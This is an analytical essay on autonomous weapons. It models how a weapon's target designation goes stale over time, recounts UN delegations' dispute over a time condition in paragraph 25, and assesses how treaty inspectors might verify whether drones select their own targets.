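Twenty minutes is 60 times as long as 20 seconds, but because the formula squares the time, it produces 3,600 times as many look-alikes.

Distance matters because the lorry can move while the weapon is in flight. If the weapon flies at 30 metres a second, three times the lorry's top speed, the radius of the circle the lorry could be in is a third of the distance flown. The expected number of look-alikes in that circle is about 0.09 over the last 500 metres, and about 560 over 40 kilometres with no update on the way. A weapon ten times as fast would cut both figures by a factor of a hundred.

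The model treats the target as equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, but a parked lorry may not have moved, so a sensible search would start at its last position. The model also treats look-alikes as spread evenly and at random, although real lorries cluster in depots and convoys. Look-alikes can move without changing the expected number in the circle, as long as about as many enter as leave.

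A lorry on a road without junctions can only be ahead of or behind its last position, so the stretch to search grows in proportion to the time out of view, not to its square. But in a column with 20 similar lorries per kilometre, that stretch contains about two look-alikes after five seconds.

The density *d* depends partly on the software. If the software can recognise a dented door, fewer lorries count as look-alikes. But if the time doubles, its description has to fit only a quarter as many vehicles to compensate. The figures are therefore a poor guide to any particular lorry, but they show why it is hard for better recognition to make up for a long gap.

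### What unbroken tracking changes

A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves the lorry unobserved for only a thirtieth of a second at a time, during which it can move at most 33 centimetres. Another lorry cannot normally be that close. Added up over the 36,000 frames in 20 minutes, the model's figures total about 0.013 look-alikes, compared with 450 when nobody looks until the end. Real trackers can still drift, as the competition results showed, but this is caused by poor tracking, not by the age of the designation.

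The risk of following the wrong vehicle builds up over repeated gaps in sight, even when each gap is short. Suppose a drone sees the lorry only once every 20 seconds. A random pick after each gap would be right 94 percent of the time, but the chance of being right 60 times in a row would be only about 2 percent. Good software would do better by using the lorry's speed and direction. Even so, a log of 60 successful re-acquisitions would not prove that the drone was still following the original lorry.

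A rule on designation therefore has to treat unbroken tracking differently from a search that resumes after a gap, although there is no natural dividing line between them. If the weapon loses sight of the lorry behind a tree for half a second, the lorry moves about five metres and the gap hardly matters. After 20 minutes, the weapon is essentially starting a new search with a description.

Unbroken tracking also doesn't keep the rest of the officer's judgement up to date. A tracker can keep the lorry in the centre of the picture while a family climbs into the back. If an average of three civilian cars an hour pass a parked lorry, the expected number is 0.017 in 20 seconds and one in 20 minutes, however well the drone tracks the lorry. Someone has to look at the picture again, or the software has to recognise the danger by itself.

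### The dispute over a time condition

The June wording of paragraph 25 excluded a system if the attackers had determined its specific target, but didn't specify how recently they had to have done so. In informal talks before the UN group's last session, and again on 31 August, Brazil proposed that the attackers should have to determine the target "and the time and circumstances of the engagement".

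According to the automatic United Nations transcript, Brazil accepted that the exclusion was meant for fire-and-forget missiles. These operate for a short time, so their operators have a better idea of the conditions in which they will strike. Brazil worried about loitering munitions that someone directs at a specific target but that may search for it for hours or days. It thought these would raise practically the same problems as autonomous weapons, especially if they were designed for use against people.

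Ireland gave the clearest reason for the change. In the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, its delegate says that the longer a system operates in space and time, the more the operator's assessment of the target degrades. That reason applies to the look-alikes in the model and to changes in the target's use and surroundings.

The chair then proposed the phrase "and the moment of engagement", which he said was meant for systems that stay dormant long after people have set their targets. Singapore objected that nobody can specify exactly when a missile or torpedo will hit a moving target. India made the same point about cruise missiles. The next morning, China added that passively activated weapons have existed since the First World War, so their operators cannot know the moment either.

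By then, delegations had several alternatives:

| Proposed by | What the attackers would have to do besides determining the target |
|---|---|
| Brazil | Determine the time and circumstances of the engagement |
| Chair | Determine the moment of engagement |
| United Kingdom | Determine the circumstances of engagement |
| United States | Determine the timing of the attack |
| Singapore | Take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack |
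| China | Nothing more, though they might also consider the moment, depending on the context |

Delegations disagreed about whether the extra condition would narrow or broaden the exclusion. Turkey pointed out that "and" would require attackers to determine both the target and the moment, so fewer weapons would qualify. Pakistan read it the same way and welcomed it for that reason. Nigeria feared that the addition would broaden the exclusion, and Belgium feared that it might exclude autonomous weapons from the characterization. Turkey and Pakistan were right about the logic, because adding a requirement to an exclusion can only narrow it.

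The objections to "moment" are convincing. A Javelin gunner cannot name the exact moment of impact, but saw the tank only seconds before it. An officer who programs a cruise missile to hit a lorry park at noon tomorrow has fixed the moment, but the officer's information will be a day old when the missile strikes. The wording could therefore exclude the cruise missile and not the Javelin, which is backwards if the concern is stale information.

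The United States wanted planners to consider "timing", a more flexible term than "moment", without having to know exactly when a strike would happen. Bangladesh had noticed that attackers might meet a requirement about the "moment" by setting a broad period and letting the system decide when to strike within it. "Timing" has much the same weakness, because an officer could authorise a six-hour search and argue that its timing had been determined.

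"Circumstances" is closer to Ireland's concern, because it can include who is near the lorry and who is using it. Brazil, the United Kingdom, France and several others preferred it to "moment". But Singapore replied that attackers can only anticipate the weather and what an adversary will do, not determine them (United Nations transcript, 1 September). It therefore proposed that attackers take the anticipated circumstances into account.

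Singapore was right about the verb, but its version would require little, since almost any planned attack takes some account of what the planners expect. Brazil answered that a weapon could then still fall outside the characterization merely because someone had determined its target, even if its operators knew nothing about the circumstances in which it would strike.

Israel objects that the critical judgement is complete once people have determined the target. This objection works well for a Javelin missile. But when a munition has searched for six hours, the software's match may be the only link between the lorry the officer designated and the one now on camera.

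Singapore and India also argued that limits on time and space belonged in a later paragraph on measures for controlling autonomous weapons, which already covered duration and geographical scope. This would keep the characterization simple, but if a long-searching munition falls outside the characterization, those measures may not apply to it. To avoid this, New Zealand said the exclusion should not exempt such weapons from otherwise relevant safeguards. France correctly pointed out that the law of war still applies to excluded weapons, but that law sets no maximum search time.

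### What the group adopted

On 3 September, the chair was still working on paragraph 25 and asked delegates not to discuss it that day, according to another United Nations transcript. The group adopted the report by consensus the next day. The opening sentence of paragraph 25, which EJIL: Talk! quotes, contains no time condition.

The chair did not mention such a requirement either when he explained the exclusion shortly before the adoption. In the United Nations transcript, he discusses who must have determined a "specific group of targets", but not the moment, timing or circumstances of an attack. Delegates had argued over the requirement for two days, so if he left it out, the group had probably dropped it. If so, a munition that spends six hours looking for one designated lorry can fall outside the characterization just as a Javelin does.

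### Limits on time, area and distance

A commander or a future treaty could still limit how long and how far a weapon may act on a designation. The main options protect against different things:

| Limit | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum time since a person last confirmed the target | Look-alikes, approaching civilians and changes in the target's use | Slow or distant weapons may run out of time |
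| Fixed search area | Strikes in places that the crew have not assessed | The target can leave, and civilians can enter |
| Maximum distance from the target's last confirmed position | Look-alikes farther away | A moving target is soon out of reach |
| Abort after losing the target | Re-acquisition of the wrong object | A target may escape by passing behind a building |
| Maximum number of strikes | Repetition of the same mistake | The weapon is less useful against a large group |

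A distance limit can backfire without a time limit. Suppose the weapon may search only within 200 metres of the lorry's last position. The expected number of look-alikes stays at 0.13 during a brief search, but the lorry can leave the circle after 20 seconds. From then on, any match the weapon finds may well be a different lorry that has driven in.

Aborting when the tracker loses the target gives the best protection against re-acquiring the wrong one, provided that the tracker detects the loss. Many trackers in the 2024 competition almost never did. A time limit is cruder, but it does not depend on detecting the loss. The weapon also needs somewhere safe to go after aborting, since a munition that crashes or destroys itself over a village can still kill people.

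A treaty that set a single time limit for every target would be too loose in a town or needlessly strict at sea. If a rule allowed an average of 0.05 look-alikes, the lorry in the model could go unobserved for about 13 seconds. In a town with 20 similar lorries per square kilometre, the limit would be about three seconds. For a warship at 30 knots, with one similar ship per 1,000 square kilometres, it would be a little over four minutes. The Pentagon's directive ties time and area to the commander's intentions, which is more adaptable than a single limit but lets a commander choose very generous limits.

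Armed forces have long worked within such limits. A 1907 Hague convention requires drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them, and torpedoes to become harmless once they miss. The landmine protocol to the convention under which the UN group now works, as amended in 1996, covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. These must have a self-destruct mechanism that works in at least 90 percent of cases within 30 days, and a backup that ensures no more than one mine in a thousand still works after 120 days. Brimstone crews could also set boundaries for the missile's search.

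These examples are good evidence that limits on time and area are practical, but not that they keep a designation up to date. A mine may stay active for weeks, and a Harpy can search for up to nine hours.

States have also accepted such limits in principle. The UN group's 2023 report called for limits on the types of target and on the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. On 3 September 2026, the chair said that one measure in his revised draft, apparently the one on these limits, essentially followed the 2023 wording.

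A limit on the number of strikes was harder to agree on. The chair proposed removing it from the draft because the text already limited the scale of the operation. Turkey supported him, arguing that nobody could sensibly set a number in advance for several platforms working together. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots replied that a system able to carry out unlimited strikes seemed "neither lawful or acceptable". It also regretted the loss of an earlier provision that would have confined weapons to a defined perimeter.

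Delegations also disagreed about when a person must approve changes to a weapon's limits. Turkey wanted the requirement to apply only while the weapon was active in an operation. Alternatively, it suggested that a person could authorise the later use of a modified system rather than approve each modification in advance, so that weapons could complete their missions despite jamming. That flexibility would be risky if it covered limits on search time. If a jammed munition could extend its own search when the time ran out, the limit would bind only munitions that still had a link, which their operators could call off anyway.

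## What an inspector could check in software and hardware

Suppose a treaty inspector is examining a strike drone whose owner has agreed to open the casing and show the code. The inspector wants to know whether the drone selects its own targets or only follows those a person marks. A reliable sign would pass the four tests for a boundary: it would be present in every weapon that selects targets, absent from weapons that only track them, unchanged by software updates, and observable by an outsider.

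### Seven things to look for

The inspector might begin with the detector's weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. A file of weights shows that some network is on board, but not what the drone does with its output. The TFL-1 module, for example, uses a network to stay on a vehicle that the pilot has marked. Other weapons select targets without weights on board. The Harpy compares radar signals with a library, and a drone that takes orders from command software may have its detector on a distant server. Working out what a network has learned is harder. Arms inspectors usually rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, but methods for interpreting neural networks do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

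Class labels are the words, such as "tank" or "person", that a program attaches to the network's output. Anyone who can open the code may be able to read them. But civilian camera drones have labels too, and a weapon could use the label "person" to avoid firing at people as well as to attack them. The owner can also change the labels in an update.

Of the things an inspector could check, the path by which a seed reaches the tracker is the closest to what the rule covers. The inspector would trace every route into the tracker and check whether a person has to act along each one. A Javelin has one route, which starts with the gunner's frame. In an Altius, a route presumably starts at the recognizer and passes through the operator's approval. But a Harpy dives on a signal and hardly needs a tracker, so it may have no seed to trace. If one network both follows a target and finds it again after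 losing it, the tracker can also switch to another object without a new seed.

A required confirmation is easier to test. In a trial, the inspector can choose not to press the confirmation button and see whether the drone attacks anyway. The result holds only for the settings loaded that day, because the owner can later make a small change to whether the drone treats silence as "no" or "yes".

The inspector can also check for a radio receiver. The lack of one is good evidence that nobody intervened during the flight, and Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, considers it strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously. But it is weak evidence about who selected the target. A Javelin gunner, for example, picks the tank before firing and has no link to the missile afterwards. Nor does a connection show that a person selected the target, since Russia's V2U has a phone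 connection and may still select its own targets.

The processor and camera are just as easy to see. In *AI Verification*, a report for the Washington research centre CSET, Mittelsteadt (2021) suggests looking for AI chips as a first check, but warns that small drones may need only an ordinary processor. Kallenborn, however, thinks a missing AI chip would strongly suggest that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. This would not hold for every weapon, since the Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, had such capabilities without an AI chip.

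Logs describe a particular attack rather than the weapon itself. A complete log would show whether a person marked the target and what the drone then followed. If the log recorded only the person's click, an inspector could not tell that the tracker had later switched from the marked lorry to another one.

| Feature | Do all selecting weapons have it? | Do tracking-only weapons lack it? | Is it safe from updates? | Can an outsider see it? |
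|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector weights | No: the detector may be elsewhere | No: some help to hold a marked target | No | Only with access to the memory |
| Class labels | No: a library of signals can do the job | No: they can serve other purposes | No | Only with access to the code |
| Seed path without a person | Mostly: a Harpy may have no seed | Yes, apart from re-acquisition | No | Only with access to the code |
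| No confirmation required | Yes | Yes: a person must mark the target | No | In a trial, for the current settings |
| No radio receiver | No: a V2U has a link | No: a Javelin has none | Yes | Yes |
| Camera and fast processor | No: a Harpy homes on radar | No: marked-target drones need them | Yes | Yes |
| Log with no human choice of target | Yes, if the log is complete | Yes, if the log is complete | Yes, once someone has sealed it | Only if the owner or a wreck supplies it |

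The two hardware features pass the tests on updates and visibility but give an inspector little evidence about target selection. An inspector can learn much more about it from the seed path and the confirmation, although an owner can change either with new software.

### Why the tracker keeps no trace

Selection happens at the moment a person or a program settles on one object. The tracker then receives only a box around that object, with no sign of whether a click or a detector produced it. Even a skilled inspector who copied the tracker's memory could not tell whether a person or a program had made the selection.

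A crew may also pick the target on one flight and let the drone search alone on the next, so no description of the drone can show whether a person or the machine chose the target on a particular flight.

This argument applies only to the tracker. Another part of the program may have stored the click, or a recording may show the cursor moving across the screen. Designers decide whether a system keeps such records, so a treaty could require the system to keep them.

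### Weapons with nothing to select with

An inspector can sometimes establish that a person selected the target without reconstructing the event. If a drone has no detector, cannot re-acquire a lost target, and receives no targets from any other source, a person must have supplied the box around the target. The inspector can test some of these conditions by experiment. With a tank in view and nobody at the controls, the drone should not respond to it. When a marked tank disappears behind a screen, the drone should report the loss and not start tracking a second tank that comes out the other side.

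This is a good reply to the argument about events, and it distinguishes between some real products. The Walleye passes, as would drones that a pilot steers to impact through an optical fibre and simple modules that lock onto a patch of pixels and make no attempt to reacquire it after losing it. The Javelin passes on the first count because it doesn't identify targets as tanks, but the inspector would have to find out how its tracker behaves after a loss.

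Many newer products would fail this check. The TFL-1, the LITAVR interceptor, the Altius and the SPICE-250 would fail because they recognise types of target. Every tracker in the 2024 competition would also fail, because each could re-acquire a target. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine.

Nobody seems to have published a count of weapons with neither function. The reply may still apply to a large share of individual weapons, because CSIS also reports that a typical strike mission takes three to six people for each first-person-view drone. But it applies to fewer of the products that makers are now developing, which are the ones the rule is meant to sort.

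Even a drone that passes inspection may not keep its status, because if it has a general-purpose computer, a detector can be installed the next day. A treaty could require a simpler design like that of the Walleye, which had no software to update, but armies would lose more targets, since by Azhnyuk's account a shadow can be enough to throw off a simple tracker.

The inspector can therefore identify some drones that cannot select targets. Among those that can, it is much harder to tell which ones always wait for a person.

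### Sealed records of each attack

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) likewise thought it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option, and they expected armed forces to reject such checks as too intrusive. They proposed checking attacks instead of weapons.

Their scheme relies on a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of characters. In Mittelsteadt's example, the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis become a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter would produce a very different string, and nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string.

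During an attack, the control station would record what the operator saw, the commands it received, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes that identify the operator and the commander. A device called a glass box, whose design everyone could inspect, would store a hash of this record and the time of the command. A second glass box on the weapon would record when the weapon fired and receive the first box's code over the radio link. The command could have caused the shot only if it came first.

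Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the hashes on regular visits, while the state kept the records. If the organisation later asked about an attack, the state would hand over the record and the inspectors would hash it again. A matching hash would show that nobody had altered the record in the meantime. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) suggests delaying the handover by months, probably not much more than a year, so that the material no longer helps the enemy. The organisation could choose attacks at random or pick those that looked suspicious, for example because a reaction was too fast for a human.

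Recording attacks requires mostly ordinary technology. Altmann notes that armed forces already routinely record their remote-control attacks, and considers the extra cost negligible. That is plausible for a large drone that returns to base, but less so for a cheap quadcopter, because a tamper-proof recorder could easily cost more than the drone's tracking module.

Weapons that destroy themselves on impact cause a bigger problem. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station just before the attack, but a drone that follows a marked target is often useful because it can continue after its link has failed, when it can no longer send data. The station could still hold a sealed record of the pilot's mark, but it would have no record of what the drone followed afterwards, so inspectors could not tell whether the tracker stayed on the marked lorry or moved to the next one. Altmann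 acknowledges that rules for self-destructing weapons still need work.

A sealed record also doesn't settle how much a person must do to count as selecting a target. Gubrud and Altmann criticized the Pentagon's 2012 definition for leaving unclear whether an operator had to move a cursor onto the target or only say "Go" when a single group was under consideration. They proposed requiring a clear, deliberate act of selection whenever there was any ambiguity, and another to start the attack. The commander would also need enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on machine recognition. An interceptor pilot who trusts the software's box around a distant speck would have trouble meeting that standard.

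A hash can show that a record is genuine, but it can't show that every attack was recorded. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register all remotely operated weapons. Their *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* adds routine inspections of factories, test sites and bases, backed by national intelligence. They expected powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing that would be hard to hide. That assumption holds less well now for small drones, which developers can test cheaply and, in the current war, in combat.

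### Opening one part of the weapon

States began regular expert discussions of autonomous weapons at the UN in 2014, and some researchers wrote about verification to inform policymakers. *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), a four-page overview by the international research panel iPRAW, describes challenges and possible solutions but does not propose a verification regime. In a separate statement, iPRAW argued that states' own weapon reviews were not enough.

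iPRAW distinguished control by design from control in use, and Peter Asaro, a member of the group that published Gubrud and Altmann's proposal, welcomed the distinction. An inspector can look for control by design in the weapon, such as a button the operator must press. Control in use exists only in how a crew fights, so an inspector needs records or witnesses to check it.

Mittelsteadt's report focuses on control by design. He argues that inspectors do not need to read all of a drone's code. Under his proposal, the system that releases the weapon would be a "verification zone", open to inspection, while navigation, fuel management and other secret parts would stay closed. Inspectors would assume that an AI might control any of the closed parts. A short piece of code, called a checkpoint, would limit what those parts can send to the open one. It might accept coordinates from a navigation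 AI but block an order to fire.

Dividing a weapon's systems into a zone open to inspectors and a closed zone would work best on a large drone that carries separate missiles. A loitering munition attacks by flying into its target, so its steering is part of the weapon, and new coordinates can amount to an order to attack. Inspectors could examine the part that arms the warhead, but if the tracker can change targets after arming, they would also need to see the tracker and how it receives its initial target. The open zone would then include much of what the owner wants to hide. Mittelsteadt expects that even suitable weapons would need gradual redesign because their parts are too interconnected today.

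Inspectors could detect later changes by storing a hash of the approved code and comparing it with a hash of the installed code at the next visit. Mittelsteadt also suggests a sensor that monitors the faint radio emissions of a running processor. In DARPA-funded research, such a method detected malicious code more than 99 percent of the time. Nobody has shown that it would work on a combat drone, and jammers and ageing chips could disturb the readings.

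### Signed software and attested chips

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to use hardware to verify the software. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates rules on AI-enabled weapons as the least verifiable, over the coming years, of the agreements it compares. It describes their verifiability as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of serious effort.

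One idea is a chip that runs a model only if the model has a signed licence. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it becomes invalid if anyone changes the model. Harack and colleagues say that reliable licensing systems for chips do not exist yet. A loose precedent is the consumer satellite-navigation receiver, which must shut down above certain speeds or altitudes so that it is no use in long-range missiles.

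Harack and colleagues describe another method that they consider less speculative. A state would load an approved model into the drone at a secure site, and the drone would encrypt it with its own key. Inspectors could later request the model's fingerprint, a short code much like a hash, from the hardware without seeing the model. Ideally this would work even on wreckage. Harack and colleagues know of nobody who has built the necessary hardware, and they guess that building it would take several years.

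Both methods identify the model, but not how the system uses its output. The same approved detector could show howitzers to an operator for selection or pass them straight to the tracker. To be useful here, the approval would also have to cover the code that links the detector to the tracker. Even then, it would not show whether the operator looked at the picture.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers attested hardware, meaning chips that can prove to an outsider how they are configured. Such a chip might prove that a drone requires a person in the loop. A companion paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), suggests that the chips could verify the behavioural limits programmed into a military system. Both papers call the idea speculative. The first leaves open how to turn an arms control promise into a rule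 that a chip can check, and how to ensure that nobody replaces the chip when a war starts.

Kallenborn proposes examining drones that have crashed or failed to explode, which does not require the owner's cooperation. Armies that use drones in large numbers lose many of them, so there are many to examine. Encryption and self-destruct devices can prevent this examination, but it has already worked on Russian Molniya drones, whose code was not encrypted.

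| Proposal | What it would prove | Access needed | Tried on weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed attack records | A command came from a registered station before the shot | Recorders, regular visits and, later, the original data | No; Altmann wants simulations first |
| Verification zones | Only a human source can trigger the firing system, on the day of inspection | Code of the firing system and its checkpoint | No |
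| Hashes of inspected code | The code is the same as at the last inspection | Repeated access to the installed code | No reported trial |
| Model fingerprints | The approved model is the one on board | A secure loading site, then the drone or its wreck | No; the hardware does not exist |
| Attested chips | The drone has a certain configuration | A special chip inside each drone | No |
| Examination of wrecks | What that drone carried and could recognise | The wreck, with readable memory | Yes, outside any treaty |

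Sealed records come closest to showing who selected the target, and record-keeping could begin with existing technology. Wrecks are the only source of evidence that has worked in practice, but they usually show a drone's capabilities rather than its crew's actions.

### Secrecy, updates, ordinary parts and numbers

States have good reasons to keep weapon designs secret. Harack and colleagues point out that an adversary could use almost any design detail to develop countermeasures. Sharing records is also risky, because human reviewers would learn about the owner's operations and staff as well as the attack in question. A computer could in principle check encrypted records without showing them to anyone, but the legal requirements would have to be written in a form that software can apply, which Harack and colleagues expect to be extremely difficult. War on the Rocks describes a trade-off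 in which more assurance may expose valuable information, while limiting that exposure leaves more doubt.

The more often software is updated, the sooner an inspector's findings go out of date. Altmann notes that an owner could load a different version soon after an inspection. Harack and colleagues discuss a device that would permanently tie one model to one chip, but it would also block legitimate updates, so an army that needs to retrain its recognizer for snow would probably refuse it.

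An inspector would learn little from the parts because they are ordinary, like the civilian computers in the Molniyas. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a chip could not easily detect that it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone carried parcels or bombs. iPRAW's *LAWS and Export Control Regimes* (2020) discusses the same difficulty in trade controls, which have to deal with software and general-purpose components.

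The number of drones would also make inspection difficult. CSIS reports that Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. If each inspection took one hour, checking a month's supply of 200,000 drones would take about 110 inspectors a year. If each type received one update a month, inspectors would also have 4,800 versions to check each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection of data centres as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Drones move, and a fleet contains far more of them than there are data centres.

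Sampling would solve part of this problem. If one drone in 100 had forbidden software, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 300 would be:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The required sample size is almost the same for a fleet of ten thousand drones as for a fleet of a million. The same calculation works for attack records, so Altmann's random checks are more practical than they sound. But inspectors must be able to sample from the whole fleet or from all attacks, and a sample of drones is useful only if the forbidden software is still installed when they arrive. Secrecy and software updates are therefore bigger obstacles than the number of drones or attacks.

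### Rules that depend less on who selected

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that states could prohibit some military uses of AI if it was clear which uses were banned and if states could verify compliance. A rule about selection does poorly on both counts, so it is worth comparing it with rules that look at something else:

| Rule | What an inspector would check | Main difficulty |
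|---|---|---|
| No armed uncrewed vehicles | Guns, bomb bays and mountings for weapons | Too many states already own them |
| No stored profile of people | Whether the weapon reacts to people as targets | Software may recognise people in order to spare them |
| Only listed types of target | What triggers the weapon in trials | Learned profiles can have unexpected triggers |
| Maximum search time | Fuel, battery and timer | It says nothing about what the weapon attacks |

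A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to check. Altmann would prefer it for that reason, but he counts around 40 countries with armed drones and does not expect those countries to give them up. The ban would also be less clear-cut for small quadcopters, which become weapons when a soldier attaches an explosive charge.

Human Rights Watch, a campaign organisation, is one of several groups that want specific protection for people. It proposes to prohibit weapons that select human targets using data such as weight, heat or sound. The law of war gives a reason for treating people separately, because attackers must spare anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, as Brehm (2019) notes in *Targeting people*. A profile based on body heat would match these people as well as it matches active fighters.

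The wording of such a ban determines what an inspector must check. If it applies only when a machine selects the person, the inspector must find out whether the machine or a pilot selected the target, and the strike would look the same afterwards in either case. If the ban covers any weapon whose software treats a detected person as a target, the inspector can test the software directly, whatever mode the crew intended to use. Pilots could still mark soldiers for a simple tracker, which can follow anything and needs no profile of a person.

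An inspector could test this version without seeing the code. The owner would keep the weapon closed while the inspector showed its camera people and watched how it reacted. If it reacted to none of the 300 people in a representative sample, the inspector could be about 95 percent confident that it would react to fewer than one in 100 similar people. The test would not cover people in unusual clothing or postures, and the owner could still change the software later.

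An inspector could check limits on target types in much the same way, though some types are easier to check than others. A library of radar signals is a finite list, so the inspector can compare it with the permitted one. Without such a list for a learned profile, a trial can miss some of what triggers it.

Limits on search time have an advantage over the other rules on software because physics partly enforces them. A drone whose battery lasts 15 minutes cannot search for six hours, whatever code its owner loads. An inspector can measure the battery in front of the owner's engineers without learning anything about the software. The owner could fit a larger battery later, but the next inspector could see it.
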